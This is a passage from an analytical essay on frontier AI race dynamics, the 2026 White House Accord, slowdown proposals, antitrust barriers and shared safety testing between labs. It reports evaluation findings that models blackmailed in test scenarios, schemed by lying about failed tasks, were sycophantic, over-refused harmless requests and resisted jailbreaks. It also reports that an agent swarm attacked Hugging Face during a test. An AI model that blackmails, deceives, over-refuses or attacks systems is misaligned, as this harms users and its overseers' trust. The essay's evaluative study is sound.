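Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and a hazard of 0.1, previously in the middle region, becomes high enough that racing is no longer an equilibrium. Rivals therefore have a reason to share safety research even if they agree on nothing else.

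### Models that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. In practice, a laboratory may use a model internally for months before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, and assumes that profits, danger and public knowledge all begin with deployment.

In a secret advance, North starts racing while South, which sees only North's older models, keeps pacing. After L years North's first faster model comes out and South starts racing too. By then North has a lead of L(1 − g), and since both now develop at full speed, South never closes it. North earns the higher profits until a disaster occurs.

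With λ = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the secret advance is worth 10 − 5e^(−0.1L), where L is the lag before South notices. That is 5 if South notices at once, and it reaches 6.67, the value of pacing, at a lag of about four years. This lag is the response window, the time the others have to respond before defecting becomes better than pacing. At λ = 0.06 the window is only about eight months. It shrinks as the danger gets smaller because the defecting firm has less to fear from the race that follows.

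The lag matters only for intermediate hazards. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the laboratories can't sustain pacing however short the lag is. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing at any lag. But they can also all end up racing at any lag, even when the danger is high.

For transparency to help, rivals have to learn how capable the unreleased models are. Tests of released models show how capable a laboratory's models were L years ago. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, which would follow a laboratory's internal research. It would have to see every advanced model the laboratory has, and its findings would have to reach the other laboratory within the response window. An evaluator that reports only to its host doesn't shorten the lag. The findings don't need to reveal how anyone built the models.

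Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities makes races more dangerous. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when both know both. The danger comes from teams discovering that they are nearly level. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the team with the better score doesn't always win. In this version, telling both teams all the capabilities is less risky than letting each know only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees a win. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the fiercer competition between rivals that learn they are close.

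The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is smaller than it looks. In both earlier models, the teams learn about strengths they cannot change, then make a single choice. An embedded evaluator would instead report a laboratory's conduct to a rival that can still respond.

Even so, better monitoring can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that can never restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier never passes the point where a firm would stop if its rival advanced no further, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn of each other's stops too slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. If they learn fairly quickly, each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. When firms also doubt each other's rationality, this preference can eliminate an equilibrium in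 which both stop early, and only even faster detection restores it.

### Three or more laboratories

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models any number of laboratories during a takeoff period, which runs from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the future earnings of all of them.

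In the main calibration, three racing laboratories finish the period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule, which sets the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. Only the figures for the common rule are results of the model, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, then adjusts the strength of the contest until they choose to do so.

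The two speeds differ because a racing laboratory demands much more safety in return for a month's delay. Under the common rule, laboratories wait another month if doing so lowers cumulative hazard by at least the discount rate r, 0.25 percent. One of N racing laboratories waits only if the reduction is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term contains N because each laboratory counts only its own 1/N share of the hazard its speed adds, and the second contains N − 1 because a laboratory can take the prize from any of its N − 1 rivals. For three laboratories, the total is 8.3 percent, 33 times what the common rule requires.

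An extra laboratory raises both terms:

| Racing laboratories | Required hazard reduction per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The table assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each additional laboratory instead adds its own hazard, the incentive to race peaks at three laboratories, though in Gan's calculations the total risk still rises with each added laboratory up to five.

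If one laboratory cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is only about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A pledge by all three to keep research at that level would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

In the model, open source slows laboratories to the pace of the common rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each laboratory's research would also raise the danger at all of them, so it would take the whole hazard into account. In the testing coalition of the treaty game, withholding results from outsiders kept members in, but here laboratories benefit from racing because they can withhold findings. I'd treat the result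 as a limiting case, because Gan notes that real releases come late, that laboratories keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what the others publish.

More safety work helps less than one might hope. If every laboratory raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the racing laboratories devote 75 percent to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4 percent. Making safety research more productive also leads laboratories to speed up, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. In the model with two firms, by contrast, faster safety work made pacing easier. Those firms could follow the threshold without risk and respond to each other, while Gan's laboratories commit to a fixed share.

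The effect of having more rivals may therefore depend on what they can see. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument about visible, irreversible stops extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will notice. Nobody has shown that the argument holds for several laboratories that can restart in secret.

### Unequal firms and disputed danger

Most of these results assume identical firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* partly relaxes this assumption, and finds that permanent pacing requires every firm to prefer joint pacing to joint racing. Suppose South's own development raises its profit at a rate of 0.35, while North's rate is still 0.3. At a hazard of 0.06, North prefers pacing, which would give it 6.67, to racing, which would give it 6.25. South would get 8 from pacing and 9.1 from racing, so it prefers racing and pacing fails, even though both firms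 face the same danger and know its size.

A firm that is well ahead may also have less reason to wait. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wide gap between two states makes the race more dangerous if enmity is high and safer if it is low. *IAEA Solution* (2022) suggests a leader could share some of its technology in return for restraint, but under some conditions this works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

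The firms also know the hazard exactly, which no real laboratory does. Suppose North and South know only that λ is either 0 or 0.12, with equal probability. If they knew the hazard was 0.06, the average of the two, they would prefer pacing. But racing is worth 10 if the hazard is 0 and 4.55 if it is 0.12, which averages 7.27, while pacing is worth only 6.67. Uncertainty alone makes both firms prefer to race, because a race that turns out to be harmless pays off for a long time. Racing would be worth even more if they could stop on learning that the hazard is high.

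Gan's numbers are just as sensitive. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12 percent, laboratories won't choose the assumed research share, however strong the contest. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these should be lower than the risk from racing because they don't assume a takeoff at full speed.

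Disagreement about the danger may be the hardest problem. Suppose North believes that λ is 0.1 and South believes that it is 0.03. South therefore values joint racing at 7.7 and races. North then earns more by racing too, even if it sincerely fears the outcome. Evidence about the hazard would help if South accepted it, and shared safety tests are one of the few ways to produce such evidence. Evidence about South's models would not help, because South isn't hiding anything.

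Doubt about a rival's willingness to stop can have the same effect. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that would both rather stop together, but each thinks the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Two rational firms become unlikely to race forever only when trust is high.

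*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) is more pessimistic. In Tan's winner-takes-all race, a catastrophe hurts the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying first with waiting, and a larger catastrophe does not make either player more likely to wait. Tan assumes that the rival's advance is already under way and that coming second is worth almost nothing. This resembles North's position against a South that never stops, where restraint did not make North safer. Fudenberg and Koh get a different answer because their firms keep earning while they wait, and a rival that sees a firm hold back may do the same. Even in Tan's race, the pressure to deploy first disappears if the winner has to share enough of the prize, because coming second is then no longer a disaster in itself.

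## The White House Accord and the 2026 plans for a joint slowdown

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The first five companies develop frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and Nvidia is best known for its AI chips. The Accord is the closest the industry has come to a formal coalition. Each company promised to supervise itself, but none promised to slow down or to test the others' models.

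### What the six companies promised

According to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company will put four layers of control in place:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
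- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that turning these steps into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

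CNA (2026) reports that the signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set dates for several steps. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates make it easy to spot a breach if a company has no auditor on 1 January. A shallow audit is much harder to detect, because each company chooses its own auditor and the reports go to its own board, not to the other signatories. Without a common method, clean reports from two companies may also not be comparable.

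The Accord sets no penalty for either breach. An offender might lose customers or its reputation, but the other five members can withhold little from it except a seat at their meetings. In the deterrence condition, c − u is close to zero, so even certain detection would deter only breaches that offer very little gain. A scandal might persuade Congress to turn the Accord into law, but that law would bind the honest members as well as the offender.

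The Accord may still hold because it requires so little. The AI newsletter thezvi points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release. FAO similarly explained large environmental treaties as promises to do roughly what the members would have done anyway.

### Proposals that go further

In July 2026, two months before the Accord, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* contains no commitments from the signatories themselves, so they cannot breach it.

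John Schulman, another signatory, hoped that the statement would create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. That could matter if companies are in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each slows down only if it expects its rival to. But the statement also describes intense pressure on every company not to slow down alone. A rival reading it learns that many people at the other companies want a joint slowdown, but that none of those companies is likely to slow down first.

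*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in September. AI was speeding up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including China's. The evaluators would have much the same access as employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

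Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI followed. A company would breach this commitment by hiding a model or a training run, and the evaluator might be the only outsider able to notice. thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. That reason is understandable, but the limited access could let a company advance in secret.

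Amodei (2026) followed on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. They could therefore stop a secret advance while it is still inside the company, which none of the voluntary plans allows.

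Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. If each model built its successor, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. The wait slows development comparatively little while a generation still takes months and people do much of the work. It would matter most if automation made generations much shorter.

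OpenAI published its own memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

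| Plan | What a breach would be | Who could see it | What the offender would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Missing a deadline or arranging a shallow audit | Outsiders can see a missing auditor; mostly insiders can see a weak audit | Reputation and perhaps customers |
| Employees' statement | Nothing, since it contains no promise | – | – |
| Voluntary embedded evaluators | Hiding a model or training run | The evaluator, if its access is wide enough | Reputation, if the evaluator reports it |
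| Amodei's proposed law | Skipping an assessment or using a new model for research too early | Regulators, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Permission to train, use or release the model |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Passing a threshold without adequate safeguards | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

### A yardstick that is hard to share

OpenAI wants to base its thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, so a lower score means better predictions.

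*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores on 22 November. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37 to 47 percent across the three models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about 50 percent.

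The measure is useful to a coalition because a company can calculate it before knowing what the model can do, while ordinary tests cover only abilities that somebody has thought to test for. But the score also depends on choices unrelated to how capable the model is.

Suppose North's and South's models predict the same text equally well, but North's tokens average four characters and South's average five. If North scores 0.80, South scores 1.00, because the same total error is spread over fewer tokens. Under a rule against going below 0.90, only North would be in breach. Measured per character, both would score 0.20. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested a correction of this kind.

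Companies also need a common test. OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code, which rivals normally can't see. Microsoft could compare its model directly because it uses the same token system and OpenAI let it use the test data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Microsoft's model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the data a special case.

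A limit would also change the incentive to cheat. Companies normally want their models to look capable, but a company close to the limit would want a worse score. It could submit an early version of its model, or train on less text of the kind in the test. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. An independent evaluator could catch the first trick by running the test on the finished model, but would need access to the training data to catch the second.

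A company could also obey the limit while improving its model in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. Pachocki notes that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its score. According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score could therefore have allowed most of the progress made in those years.

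PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the proposal does not yet specify where the first limit would be. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the proposal also doesn't define the safety milestone for passing the limit or specify who would check it. Anthropic had not published comparable scores when OpenAI released its own, possibly for legal reasons. It had just listed its shares and was restricted in what it could say publicly until 14 December.

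For now, perplexity is probably more useful for tracking one company's progress than for comparing companies. Rivals can learn something from a sudden improvement in OpenAI's score even if they can't compare it with their own.

### What companies did alone

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy an unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. By June, it said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. This condition protects Anthropic from slowing down alone, but if every company sets the same condition, none of them has to slow down first.

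OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". Late that month it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. In its memo, OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

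In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models. The company says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and it is moving over 100 more employees to safety projects.

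Google did not visibly slow down. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it.

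Outsiders cannot easily confirm that Anthropic gave up anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The 14-day rule is just as hard to check because it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

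One reason to believe the delay was real is that Anthropic had already described it in October, in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors can therefore sue a company under securities law for lying about its restraint, even when its rivals have no way to punish the lie. But Anthropic also says in the prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", so investors would struggle to sue if it didn't slow down in the future.

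### Why antitrust law limits punishment too

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal problem because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, meaning that courts will not consider any justification for them.

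In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a joint pause could fall into the second category because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an engineers' association that claimed competitive bidding would endanger the public.

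Courts are more likely to apply the rule of reason if the restraint is ancillary, meaning that it supports a legitimate joint project. Suppose the four developers who share safety tests promise not to train on one another's test questions. A court would probably see that promise as part of the testing, since the tests would be worthless without it. Their promise not to train larger models until the tests end is harder to defend, because they could share tests without it. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes agreeing to slow down from investing jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

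Existing antitrust exemptions offer only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures and limits damages for those that notify the government. These protections suit a shared testing laboratory better than an agreement to do less research. A promise by federal officials not to prosecute would not be enough because, as Felstead notes, private plaintiffs can seek triple damages and state attorneys general can bring their own cases.

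The same law makes it harder to punish a defector. Felstead points out that commitment, verification and consequences for defection would prove that an agreement exists. In the deterrence condition, verification raises p and exclusion lowers u, so these measures make the coalition more credible but also easier to prosecute. If North, East and West jointly cut South off from their test results, the exclusion itself could look like an illegal boycott.

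Companies face less antitrust risk if each decides for itself whether to slow down. Felstead sees little risk when a company pauses on its own under public pressure. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies punish a rival for speeding up by speeding up again themselves, which also requires no agreement. But rivals create a new antitrust risk if they privately exchange development plans so that they can respond this way. Relying on published information, such as OpenAI's perplexity scores, may be safer.

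Under an intermediate design, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which decides when a company must pause. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test could still hold back another's products. A statute is the cleanest solution because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Amodei wants legislation partly because it would also bind companies unwilling to cooperate. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

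### The cartel objection

Some critics think antitrust law rightly hinders a joint slowdown. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown would let unprofitable companies cut their spending on training without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. Regulation would then burden newcomers, who can't afford as many lawyers. The article compares embedded evaluators to the published rates that once helped railway cartels catch members who secretly offered discounts.

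The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative notes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, got some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of Open Philanthropy now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, who is Amodei's sister. The magazine also says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Amodei's rules would put his associates in control of the whole industry.

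These ties could weaken a coalition even if every evaluation is correct, because rivals might suspect an evaluator with ties to Anthropic of being lenient with Anthropic and strict with them. They would then doubt both its reassurances and its accusations. Amodei's proposed law would have government agencies test models or license others to do so. That could help if the regulator also chose who examines each company. Critics of regulation reply that nobody has explained how to keep the regulator honest.

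The argument about costs is probably right in part, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would be harmful, because the same restraint can both raise profits and reduce danger. If slowing down saves money, members also have less reason to defect than Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests, since development costs nothing in that model. The evidence that a cartel already exists is weak. The Accord doesn't limit anyone's output, and Google was releasing new models while Anthropic held some back.

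The railway comparison is more troubling, because the monitoring that enforces a safety promise could enforce an agreement on prices or release dates just as well. Felstead therefore favours a narrow exemption with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. For example, evaluators could report safety breaches without passing on product plans. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause and states to remain free to pass stricter laws. These requests suggest that he isn't mainly seeking protection for his own company, but they don't prove it, since large companies can bear strict rules more easily than small ones.

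Other critics consider pacing far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Developers outside the Accord

The six signatories do not include Microsoft, any Chinese developer, or the companies behind leading open-weight models such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, which anyone can download and run. Many of these companies are Chinese.

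Amodei estimates that American models are usually six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers keep their speed, the members could take between four and eight six-week delays before losing that lead. Each delay shrinks the lead and makes the next one riskier. Because the members share the lead, one that expects the others to use it up has less reason to save any of it.

An outsider that stays behind the frontier mostly threatens the members' sales, but one whose AI becomes more capable than safety work can handle also makes the members' restraint less effective. Some outsiders may struggle to reach that level. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of copying Claude, and a developer that relies on copying can catch up with the leaders more easily than it can overtake them.

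Members that restrict their models can also lose customers to open-weight models. After the July attack, Hugging Face wanted AI help to work out what the agents had done. According to The American Conservative, Claude's restrictions on cybersecurity requests hindered this, so the company used GLM, an open model, instead. If members adopt stricter safeguards together, they stop losing such customers to one another but may lose more to outsiders.

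A law could bring in the American outsiders, but not the Chinese ones. Amodei therefore wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while it seeks an agreement with China. The controls could preserve the lead that gives the members time to slow down, but they also make China less likely to see the plan as a shared safety measure. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

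## Developers and governments that share safety testing

The White House Accord lets each company choose its own auditor. Some developers and governments have gone further by testing models for one another or agreeing to share their own test results. These arrangements resemble the testing coalition of North, South, East and West, except that they depend on goodwill instead of stakes and penalties.

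### Two rivals test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own alignment evaluations on the other's models. These tests check whether a model tends to act harmfully or against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving a user or helping a criminal. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were already public. Both companies ran the tests through the API, which outside programmers use to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models so that the filters wouldn't block the tests.

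*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. In the largest test, an agent based on Claude played the user in long conversations, and another copy of Claude scored the replies, normally without being told which model had written them. No model from either company was egregiously misaligned. On most tests, OpenAI's o3 did about as well as Anthropic's best models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users with crimes such as planning a terrorist attack. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, agreeing with users too readily.

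o3 also refused the most harmless requests, in about 4 percent of conversations, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4. In separate scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent.

OpenAI (2025) published its half on the same day, 27 August:

| What OpenAI tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Users try to extract it from the model's hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
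| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| Answering factual questions without web access | Questions about real people and other facts | Claude refused up to 70 percent; o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors |
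| Scheming, such as lying about a failed task | 13 staged tasks, 100 runs each | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Each company's tools worked best on its own models. OpenAI's automatic grader often marked an answer as a failure when the model declined by steering the user towards something harmless, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. Anthropic's software described tools to the models in plain text, a format that OpenAI's models weren't used to, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 percent of conversations. Other biases favoured the rival's models. For example, OpenAI had built some of its attacks by looking for weaknesses in its own models, which gave Claude an advantage against those attacks. Both companies therefore warn against precise comparisons.

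These biases matter for any coalition that wants to punish members for bad results. If the four developers had excluded members because of a score that a rival gave them, the rival's software would have caused some of the exclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results before publishing, which let each look for such misunderstandings. In a coalition with penalties, members could also use the same exchange to negotiate a milder report.

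### What the other company can check

If Anthropic says that GPT-4.1 gave a simulated user instructions for a bomb, OpenAI can repeat the conversation to check. A report of no problems is as hard to trust here as it was among the four developers, and Anthropic could also have left out a problem it found. Even sincere testers may differ in skill. OpenAI called the evaluations straightforward to run, but Bowman and colleagues thought such work takes substantial logistical effort and often requires experience with models the tester doesn't know well.

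A tester who uses the API cannot be sure of having examined the product people use, because ChatGPT, for example, adds instructions and filters that the API lacks. Digital fingerprints would not help, because a tester who can only send a model questions cannot take its fingerprint.

OpenAI could read and quote Claude's step-by-step reasoning, while Anthropic could not run any test that required the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Two developers that make the same promise to open their models to each other may therefore get quite different amounts of evidence.

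### The second agreement

Early in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers worked on a legally binding agreement to test each other's models again, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, which relays a September report in The Information. Each company would have given the other API access to its commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. The draft did not cover unreleased models, so the tests would have come too late to delay a launch. OpenAI's embedded evaluators, by contrast, can examine some models before release.

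It is unclear what happened to the agreement. SBS reports that a person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had finalized the agreement before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and that both companies declined to comment. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes the talks as still under way, while *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) repeats a claim that the companies abandoned the agreement for unknown reasons. SBS's account is probably the safest to rely on because it claims the least.

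Ehsan suggests two reasons, besides antitrust law, why it is difficult for developers to agree to test each other's models. One is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Anyone who can test a model through an API can also collect its answers, and a promise to delete them is hard to verify. The other is legal liability. If Anthropic warns OpenAI in writing about a fault and OpenAI releases the model anyway, an injured customer can use the warning to show that OpenAI knew. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company more reason to act on a warning, but it also gives the company a reason to avoid testing that could lead to one. A law requiring every company to take part would remove the advantage of staying out.

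Elon Musk and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman have both endorsed rival developers testing each other's AI systems. Musk wants the testing to happen before release, which would make the results much more useful but require much more sensitive access. A developer can end the cooperation at any time by cutting off access. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the same month that the two published their results.

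Anthropic expects direct coordination to remain a small part of its testing. It prefers to publish its test materials so that any developer or outside evaluator can use them. Publishing avoids negotiating with each rival, but it doesn't commit any of them to running the tests.

### Sharing what each company finds

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit. Its founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, opened membership in 2023 to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to work together. In June testimony, the Forum's executive director listed six members: the four founders, Amazon and Meta (Meserole, 2026). That list differs from the White House Accord's signatories, which include xAI and Nvidia but not Amazon or Microsoft.

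In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement on sharing information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data
- threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities of concern, such as those that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack

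The Frontier Model Forum describes the agreement as voluntary and says it enables members to share. By that description, a member that finds a new jailbreak and keeps it secret breaks no rule, so there is no compliance to measure. The Forum also distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, in which a company typically must inform an authority within a set time after something goes wrong.

Members can check much of what they receive. If Microsoft passes on a jailbreak, Google can try it on Gemini within minutes. But Google cannot tell what Microsoft has left out. Suppose an honest member finds something worth sharing in 30 percent of quarters. About one honest member in four would then have nothing to share for a year, so a year of silence is weak evidence that a member is withholding findings. Three years of silence would be suspicious, since only about 1 percent of honest members would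 go that long, but by then it would be far too late to respond.

There can also be good reasons to withhold a finding. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed three tiers for sharing the results of biological safety tests, because full publication could help somebody misuse them (*Annual Report FY24 FY25*, 2025). Restricting the most dangerous results to a few readers seems sensible, but then fewer people can notice if a result is missing, and a company hiding a fault can cite the same concern about misuse.

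Members of the agreement still have something to lose, because the others could withhold their reports from a company that never contributes. A company that receives five others' warnings may well find more of its own weaknesses than it could alone. However, withholding reports would sometimes punish a company that had nothing to report. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has itself called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing.

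The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that these three members of the Forum hoped to launch a separate safety standards organisation by early 2027, without government oversight. They can do this without leaving the Forum, but if the new body takes over the most useful exchanges, the other three members will lose much of what makes membership worthwhile.

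### Governments that test together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Commission as members. Its institutes have run several joint exercises:

| Date | What the institutes tested | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model, as a proof of concept | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |
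| July 2025 | Whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan |

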